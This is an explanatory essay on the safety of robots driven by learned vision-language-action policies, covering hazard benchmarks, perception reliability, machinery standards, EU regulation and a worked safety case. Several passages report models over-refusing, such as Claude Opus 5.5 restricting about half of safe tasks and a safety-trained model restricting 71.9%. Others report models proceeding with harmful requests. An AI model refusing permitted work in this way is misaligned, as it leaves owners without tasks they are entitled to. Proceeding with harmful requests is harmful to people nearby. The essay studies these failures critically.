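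GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. Scores were lower on questions closer to a robot's work, with the top models reaching 74% when judging how an action would change the risk. Recognition was also worse on video than on text, by a reported 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. In the image test, a model might be told that the robot can lift at most 10 kg with one arm and then asked to point to objects the robot can safely pick up. Models violated such limits at rates from 38.6% to 75%.

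Gemini 2.5 Pro also made timing errors. Its estimates of the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury were off by about 0.75 seconds on average, which is longer than the 0.43 seconds a cup takes to fall from a kitchen counter to the floor.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones still have the problem. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that a newer model finds the video frame in which a key event happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and a mean error of 0.96 seconds. At a pouring rate of 50 ml per second, stopping 0.96 seconds late would add 48 ml, enough to overflow a nearly full cup. This test differed from the earlier one, so the two timing errors are not directly comparable.

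*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 1,092 decisions from single images and 540 from sequences of images. For each decision, a model had to choose a response, such as proceeding, refusing, adding safeguards or calling a person, then identify the risk and propose a workable next action. Claude Opus 5.5 got all three parts right in 56.1% of the single-image cases and 61.5% of the sequences. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% and 57.2%. When Astra correctly chose to add safeguards in a sequence and identified the risk, its proposed next action still failed 27.1% of the time.

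The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, erred mostly on the side of caution. It proceeded in only 4.6% of the single-image cases that needed an intervention, but it restricted 49.2% of the safe tasks. Some smaller models built for robots erred the other way. RoboBrain2.0-7B, for example, went ahead with 83.5% of the harmful requests in the sequences. Training can shift this balance without improving judgement in every respect. After Cui and colleagues trained a small model on safety examples, it accepted none of these harmful requests but restricted 71.9% of the safe tasks in the sequences.

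All the images came from video generators, and another AI model graded the explanations and proposed actions. GPT-5.6 Sol got 32.3% of the single-image cases right without seeing the image, so some answers could be worked out from the wording of the tasks. Poor results on such a test are a warning, but the test cannot show that a robot would recognise the same hazard through its own camera in a dim kitchen.

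### Harmless steps that add up

Suppose a robot tidying a flat puts a box in the hallway, closes the front door and leans a rolled-up rug against it. Each step is harmless by itself, but together they may block the only way out in a fire. The rug's final position is dangerous because of the box and the door, not because of how the robot moved it. Brunke and colleagues designed a filter that covers relationships such as "above" and "around", but they leave "blocking" to future work.

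*SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, calls a run an unsafe success if the robot completes the instruction but the motion or the result is hazardous. Counting collisions can miss such runs. One remedy is to test conditions at different times. *EMBGuard* (2026) explains that IS-Bench, a set of 161 simulated household scenarios, checks some conditions immediately before an action and others only at the end. For example, the stove must be off before the robot puts a towel on it, while a clear exit may need checking only at the end. *CAPSafe* (2026) uses 18 long household tasks, such as making breakfast, to test whether a model that can judge single actions also produces safe plans.

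According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), models in one earlier test in simulated homes rejected only 5–10% of hazardous instructions. In another, even models that perceived hazards well almost never refused.

An engineer could write a barrier for the blocked exit if the robot's state included every door and every object in the hallway. But with 100 objects and the 12 spatial relationships in Brunke and colleagues' system, there are 118,800 possible rules about one object's position relative to another. Nobody can write that many by hand, so developers ask a language model. Checking pairs might also miss the blocked exit, because it involves three objects.

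### A rule about knives must recognise knives

A robot can be unsafe even when the mathematics of its semantic filter is sound. If the software labels a laptop as a tray, it places no forbidden column above the laptop, and the filter lets the cup pass. The proof that the gripper stays out of forbidden regions is still correct, but it does not cover the missing region. Similarly, a rule about knives works only if the knife is recognised, usually by a learned model, and the separation argument was supposed to make trust in such models unnecessary.

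The robot's knife detector would have to be very reliable. Suppose the robot picks up a knife ten times an hour, and one in every 1,000 unrecognised knives injures someone. To keep injuries to at most $10^{-7}$ per hour, the detector may miss no more than one knife in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take a test of about 300,000 knives without a miss, in conditions like those of the home. Each new detector would need a new test.

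*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a learned filter that accepts new constraints in words, so an owner could add a rule without reprogramming the robot. The study also evaluates how well eleven vision-language models detect constraint violations. Such a filter can be separate from the policy, but even with this flexibility, its safety still depends on learned perception.

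Developers acknowledge this limit. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) places reasoning about common-sense hazards above separate low-level systems for physical safety, such as collision avoidance. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that its models' ability to stop when a person enters their work area "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare and other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. This restriction clearly covers handing out medicine, and it would also cover slicing food beside a child.

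### Reducing the need for recognition

The most dependable safeguard is to restrict what the robot can reach. An owner can lock away medicines and knives, and give the robot cups with lids. A canteen could keep its only knife in a holder with a switch, so that the controller lowers the speed and force limits whenever the holder is empty. An engineer can verify the switch without knowing anything about the policy. Restricting access works as long as somebody controls which objects enter the workspace, as in a factory cell. In a home, anyone can leave a knife on the counter, and the robot may pick it up.

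The robot could also treat every unidentified object as sharp, hot and full of liquid. Failing to identify a sponge would then only waste time. But this does not help when the detector mistakes a knife for a spoon with high confidence, and the assumptions can conflict, since a cup has to stay upright while a knife should point down. Too much caution also blocks safe tasks. At the 60% precision that Brunke and colleagues measured, two out of five rules forbid something harmless. If a robot refuses half its safe tasks, its owner has a reason to switch the rules off.

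A second, independently built detector helps if it fails in different situations from the first. If two detectors each miss 1% of knives and their errors are independent, both miss one knife in 10,000. If the second misses half of the knives that the first misses, perhaps because both use the same dim image, both miss one in 200. A different kind of sensor is therefore better than a second network on the same camera. A barcode reader can check a medicine box against a prescription, and a thermal camera can detect a hot drink, although a polished steel pot may look cooler than it is. Each sensor covers one hazard that somebody anticipated. The barcode does not show whether the person taking the box is the patient.

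Some tasks can stay under a person's control. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether a model requests human help when it is uncertain. But if the model decides when to request help, safety depends on the model again. In Cui and colleagues' sequences, Claude Opus 5.5 failed to call a person in 9.4% of the cases that needed one, and handed over 22.2% of the cases the robot could have resolved itself. People who receive many unnecessary requests may start to approve them without looking. A fixed rule is stronger, such as requiring a nurse to unlock the medicine drawer and check the box before the robot delivers it.

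Premise 5 can therefore hold approximately where somebody controls the objects, the people and the tasks, and simple sensors cover the remaining hazards. It fails for a general-purpose robot in an ordinary home. There, the lower layers can still limit how hard the arm hits someone, but developers also need evidence about how reliably the robot's learned models recognise objects, people and the consequences of a plan.

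## Standards and the safety case

Machine-safety engineers had a procedure for gathering evidence long before robots used learned policies, and it still determines most of what the developer of a workplace robot has to show. One example is a cell in which a fixed arm controlled by a VLA sorts small parcels at a bench where people also work. The arm has 16 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg gripper, and the parcels weigh up to 1 kg.

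### From hazards to safety functions

The engineer first writes down the limits of the machine, meaning its tasks, surroundings and users. The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), also requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a worker reaching past the arm to free a stuck parcel. Within these limits, the engineer identifies the hazards, estimates each risk from the severity and probability of injury, and decides which risks to reduce. The limits are harder to define for a vision-language-action (VLA) model because its task depends on what people tell it. If workers can type any instruction, the task has no limits, so the engineer would restrict them to a short list of sorting instructions.

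The law also fixes the order in which manufacturers reduce risks, as does ISO 12100, the general standard for machine risk assessment:

1. Eliminate the hazard by design or, if that is impossible, make the risk as small as possible.
2. Add protective measures, such as guards, for the risks that remain.
3. Tell users about whatever risk is left.

If the policy opens the gripper in mid-swing, a parcel released 1 m above the floor at 1 m/s lands about 45 cm further on, possibly on someone's foot. The engineer can first lower the arm's path, then fit a side panel, and finally put up a warning sign, but the sign can't replace a panel where one could be fitted. Better training might also reduce the number of dropped parcels, but the engineer can count on that only with evidence of how often the new policy still drops one.

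A protective measure that relies on the control system is a safety function. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related machine controls, grades these functions from performance level a to e. The required level depends on whether the injury could be permanent, whether people are exposed often, and whether they can usually get out of the way. In the parcel cell, an arm moving at 1 m/s could permanently damage an eye, and people work near it all day, but they can usually see it coming. The required level is therefore d. It would be e if people could not avoid the arm.

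In the last step, validation, the engineer tests whether each function does what the risk assessment assumed. For a scanner that slows the arm when someone approaches, this includes measuring the stopping distance with the heaviest parcel and unplugging a sensor to check that the arm stops.

### What performance level d covers

Each performance level is a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Level d runs from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, so it allows an average of less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. A failure is dangerous if it would prevent the safety function from acting when needed. A scanner that stops the arm for no reason has failed safely. The Franka data sheet gives a figure of less than $10^{-7}$, which is stricter than level d requires, but this is not enough to establish level e because the level also depends on how the circuit is built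 and how well it detects its own faults.

Engineers calculate this probability from the failure rates of components. Suppose a single stop circuit fails dangerously once in 100 years on average, or $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ times per hour, which narrowly misses level d. With two independent circuits and a daily check of both, the stop fails only if both break within the same day, and the rate falls to

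$$\lambda^2 T = (1.1\times10^{-6})^2 \cdot 24 \approx 3\times10^{-11}\ \text{per hour}$$

In practice some causes, such as overheating, break both circuits at once. If one failure in 50 has such a cause, the rate at which both circuits fail is about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, almost all of it from shared causes.

A design error is the extreme case of a shared cause. If a programmer enters 2.5 m/s instead of 0.25 m/s as the speed limit and both circuits run the same program, both will let the arm go too fast every time. Engineers cannot predict from component data how often programmers make such mistakes. Safety standards therefore address design errors through the development process, which must include written requirements, reviews, coding rules and tests. The requirements for this process are stricter at higher levels.

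Chip makers make separate claims for systematic failures and random hardware failures. A February 2026 product brief from Nvidia describes the development process for its IGX Thor robot computer as compatible with safety integrity level (SIL) 3 of the standard IEC 61508. For random hardware failures, the brief claims SIL 3 only for a separate "safety island" on the chip. For the rest, it claims SIL 2, which covers the same range of probabilities as performance level d. Neither claim covers how often a neural network running on the chip fails to recognise a person. If training has left a network unable to detect people who crouch behind a trolley, it will miss them even when the hardware works correctly and the code has no programming mistakes.

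### Why testing cannot qualify the policy

If component data and development rules cannot give a failure rate for a learned policy, a developer might try to measure one. Suppose the policy causes dangerous failures at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

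$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show a dangerous failure rate below one per million hours, the developer needs three million hours without a dangerous failure. If one occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. Showing the stricter figure on the Franka data sheet would take ten times as many failure-free hours.

The formula also assumes that neither the policy nor its operating conditions change. A test with cardboard boxes does not cover the soft, oddly shaped packages that arrive before Christmas. Retraining restarts the count, so a developer who retrains every month would need more than 4,000 robots to complete the test before the next version.

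Developers can partly get around this. If someone is within the arm's reach only 5% of the time, 150,000 hours of testing with someone in reach would be enough, but the developer would need evidence that the 5% figure holds at every site. Simulation can supply millions of hours, but it measures the simulated robot's failure rate, which may differ from the real one's. Testing works well for more modest claims. Sorting 3,000 parcels without dropping any shows that the policy drops fewer than one in 1,000, and at ten parcels a minute this takes five hours.

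Engineers therefore keep the policy outside the safety function. In the parcel cell, performance level d applies to the scanner, the safety controller and the brakes, and the VLA needs no performance level. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about large models in vehicles, drones and robots. They argue that a model's strong benchmark scores do not establish that the whole system fails safely, and that developers should build assurance around the model instead of relying on it for safety.

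The proposal is stricter than current practice with VLAs. It prefers an architecture in which large models help to interpret a scene or suggest a plan but do not directly control the machine. Explicit descriptions of objects and their relations sit between the models and the machine's controls, so that conventional software can check them. A VLA that maps images directly to motion lacks these descriptions and fits only the proposal's runtime layer, which uses the Simplex architecture.

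### Learned perception inside a safety function

Some safety functions need to distinguish people from objects, which a laser scanner cannot do. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) separates AI used inside a safety function from conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. The parcel cell uses conventional safety functions. Nvidia's Halos for Robotics, announced in 2026, uses AI inside the safety function.

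The humanoid maker Agility is building Halos into the system that detects people near its robot Digit. Nvidia gives more detail about another use, in which cameras mounted around a warehouse supervise a robot forklift:

1. Perception software tracks people and vehicles in the camera images and reports events, such as a person entering the loading area.
2. A monitor looks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data.
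3. Another program combines the events from several cameras, and discards those that arrive too late or with too little confidence.
4. A decision program on the chip's isolated safety island stops the robot, changes its speed or switches its onboard protection off and on.

When the forklift drives into a trailer, its own sensors misclassify the walls and cargo as obstacles, so it crawls or stops. If the cameras show nobody in the loading area, the decision program mutes the onboard protection and the forklift drives at full speed. The protection comes back on when a worker enters or the images deteriorate.

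The decision program is a finite state machine, which moves between a few defined states by fixed rules, so an engineer can check it exhaustively. The perception software is the weak part. Suppose workers enter the loading area ten times an hour while the protection is off, and every missed entry counts as a dangerous failure. To stay below one such failure in a million hours, the system must miss fewer than one entry in ten million, and demonstrating this would take 30 million entries without a miss. Nvidia claims that the system protects more reliably than onboard sensors alone, but does not publish a miss rate.

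The monitor helps when a light fails or steam covers a lens. It does less for a person half hidden behind a pallet in ordinary light, because that image may look much like the training data. If the software drops an uncertain report of a person, the decision program must not take the missing report to mean that the area is empty. Nvidia lets customers change this logic, so each customer has to show that their version handles missing reports safely.

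Learned perception is easier to justify if it can only add protection. If cameras in the parcel cell only slowed the arm earlier than the scanner would, the scanner would still protect anyone the cameras missed. In the trailer, the muted sensors do not protect a person whom learned perception misses.

Certification is still in progress. Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026) reports that the testing company TÜV Rheinland was inspecting the hardware and software for certification readiness at the launch. Nvidia also runs an accredited inspection laboratory, which is checking Digit's safety software before an independent agency decides on final certification. This arrangement saves customers from reassessing the whole platform, but the first inspector, Nvidia, has a commercial interest in the product.

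### The standards for robots

The applicable robot standard depends on where the robot works and whether it can stand without power. For the parcel cell, it is ISO 10218. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), treats an industrial robot as an incomplete machine because the hazards of an arm can't be fully listed without a tool or a task. Part 2 covers the finished application, so the company that installs the cell has to assess the gripper, the parcels and the layout. The 2011 edition already required level d with two channels by default, unless a risk assessment justified something else. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) describes the new edition as the first major revision since 2011.

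ISO 13482 covers robots used in homes, shops and other service settings. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the second edition covers physical contact between robots and people and adds information on functional safety. In June 2026 it was a final draft awaiting approval, due to replace the 2014 edition. The certification company Intertek already advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026".

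No existing standard fully covered balancing robots in factories. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes actively balanced machines, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites. The draft standard ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not cover humanoids in homes. A second part will deal with complete applications.

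In June 2026, ISO 25785-1 was still a committee draft. ISO lists no publication date, and a committee draft normally goes through at least one more round of voting before it is published, so 2028 is a reasonable guess.

The rules for AI inside safety functions are also unfinished. The 2024 ISO/IEC document is a technical report, which describes methods but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements. According to a project page from DIN, the German standards body, the first part of TS 22440 covers subjects including terminology, risk factors, processes and architectures. The third part contains examples, and the comment period on a committee draft of it closed in April 2026. Until these documents are published, a manufacturer with a learned person detector has to agree with its assessor on what evidence is sufficient.

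### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. Parts of it resemble the separation argument in legal form. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. For example, a policy that could raise its own speed limit near people would break this rule.

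The Regulation also prohibits control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" from making the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. The lower layers can enforce the movement space but cannot distinguish sorting a parcel from throwing it away, so meeting the task requirement depends on the VLA and the people who instruct it. Software-based safety systems in such machines must also record data on their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year.

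Independent assessment is compulsory for some machines that use machine learning. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires it for safety components with self-evolving behaviour that ensure safety functions, and for machinery with such systems built in. A VLA outside the safety functions does not by itself make assessment compulsory, but a learned person detector might. This gives manufacturers a legal reason to keep the policy outside the safety functions.

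It is unclear whether the rule covers learned policies, because the Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A network that a manufacturer trains once and then freezes does not evolve in use, so on a narrow reading the rule does not cover it. Intertek (2025) warns that the term is interpreted much more broadly than many technologists assume.

Humanoids may also have difficulty meeting the Regulation. It requires that a power failure not create a hazardous situation and that machinery be stable enough not to fall over. A standing humanoid violates both requirements when its battery fails. If the state of the art cannot meet an objective, the Regulation requires the design to come as close as possible. ISO 25785-1 could specify how close a humanoid in a factory has to come.

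The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made a further amendment in July 2026. The Council of the European Union (2026) explains that applying both the machinery law and the AI Act in full could lead to overlaps, so most of the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems will no longer apply to machinery directly. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

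That leaves up to 18 months in which the Machinery Regulation applies without the additions. In the meantime, according to the legal text in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

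The law's rules on later changes matter most to developers who retrain their models. A "substantial modification" is one that the manufacturer did not plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires either new protective devices involving changes to the safety control system or new measures for stability or strength. Software changes can qualify. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. If a customer retrains the VLA in the parcel cell and the existing scanner and speed limits still give enough protection, the change is probably not substantial. But somebody has to check that they do, which requires a record of the assumptions behind the scanner and speed limits.

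### A safety case for the parcel cell

A safety case can provide that record. It divides a top claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For the parcel cell, the top claim could be that the arm does not expose trained adult workers to an unacceptable risk of injury while it sorts closed parcels of up to 1 kg.

The table lists six supporting claims and how three kinds of change affect them. It assumes the arm has a rated force limit, which some makers offer but Franka does not.

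| Claim | Main evidence | Retrained VLA | New gripper | New object type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard list is complete | Risk assessment, trial logs | Reopen | Reopen | Reopen |
| Near people, the arm stays within 0.25 m/s and 50 N | Level d functions, fault tests | Keep | Reopen | Keep up to 1 kg |
| Contact within these limits does not injure | Impact measurements | Keep if measured in the worst pose | Reopen | Reopen if heavier or sharper |
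| The arm slows before anyone can reach it | Scanner rating, stopping tests | Keep | Reopen | Reopen if objects extend its reach |
| A stop leaves the cell safe | Brake tests, gripper tests without power | Keep | Reopen | Reopen |
| Handling the parcels harms nobody | Intake rules, side panels, drop tests | Reopen | Reopen | Reopen |

By the separation argument, four of the six claims still hold after retraining, but only if the new model still sends positions, runs on its own computer and cannot access the safety settings. The other two claims depend on what the policy does. A retrained model might shake stuck parcels loose or squeeze soft ones harder without exceeding a speed or force limit. For these two claims, testing on a few thousand parcels and fitting a sturdy side panel can be enough, because the remaining harm is small.

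Every claim in the safety case has to be checked again when the robot gets a new gripper, even though the gripper involves no learning. If the new gripper weighs 2.5 kg instead of 1 kg, the arm's effective mass rises from 10 to 11.5 kg by the ISO/TS 15066 estimate. If the arm then traps a hand against the bench at 0.25 m/s while pushing with 50 newtons, the peak force is 287.5 newtons instead of 272, which is above the 280-newton limit for brief contact. Lowering the speed to 0.24 m/s brings the force back within the limit. The engineer also has to check the new gripper's edges and whether it keeps hold of a parcel when the power fails.

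New objects can be harder to assess than new hardware. If the company starts to accept unboxed kitchen knives, limits based on blunt contact no longer apply. Lithium batteries in parcels can catch fire if the gripper punctures them. The simplest response is to exclude such objects at intake, so that the claim depends on a rule staff can check rather than on the VLA recognising a battery.

Zheng and colleagues propose tracking such dependencies with a contract for each interface between learned and conventional software. The contract lists the conditions a component depends on and the properties its output should have. It covers units, timing, uncertainty and what the component reports when it cannot produce a reliable output. Developers number the versions of each contract and revise it along with the model, the training data and the conditions of use. For the arm, the contract would state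 that speed near people stays within 0.25 m/s for any position command, provided the gripper weighs 1 kg. Anyone who fits a heavier gripper can then see that the speed limit is no longer guaranteed.

The proposal is a research agenda and includes no trial on a robot. Zheng and colleagues list combining different kinds of evidence as an unsolved problem. In the parcel cell, for example, there is no accepted way to combine a scanner's calculated failure rate, the results of a drop test of 3,000 parcels, and an engineer's judgement that the hazard list is complete.

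### Objections to safety cases

Some safety researchers distrust the safety case as a method. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, and that analysts should instead look for ways it could be unsafe. The best-known example is the safety case for the British Nimrod, one of which was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed serious fire hazards. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that an aircraft with decades of service was safe.

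A team that has just retrained its VLA has a similar incentive to mark entries in the table "keep", because each one saves work. Some of these entries are easy to get wrong. For example, the impact measurements carry over only if they included the arm's worst pose, and a busy team may have tested only the poses that the old policy used.

Without a safety case, the team would still have this bias, because it would make the same assumptions without writing them down. It helps to pay someone outside the team to attack the claims, and to include predictions that can turn out wrong. If the case predicts fewer than one dropped parcel in 1,000 and the cell's log shows three, the team has to reopen the claim about handling parcels, even if nobody has changed the model, the gripper or the parcels.
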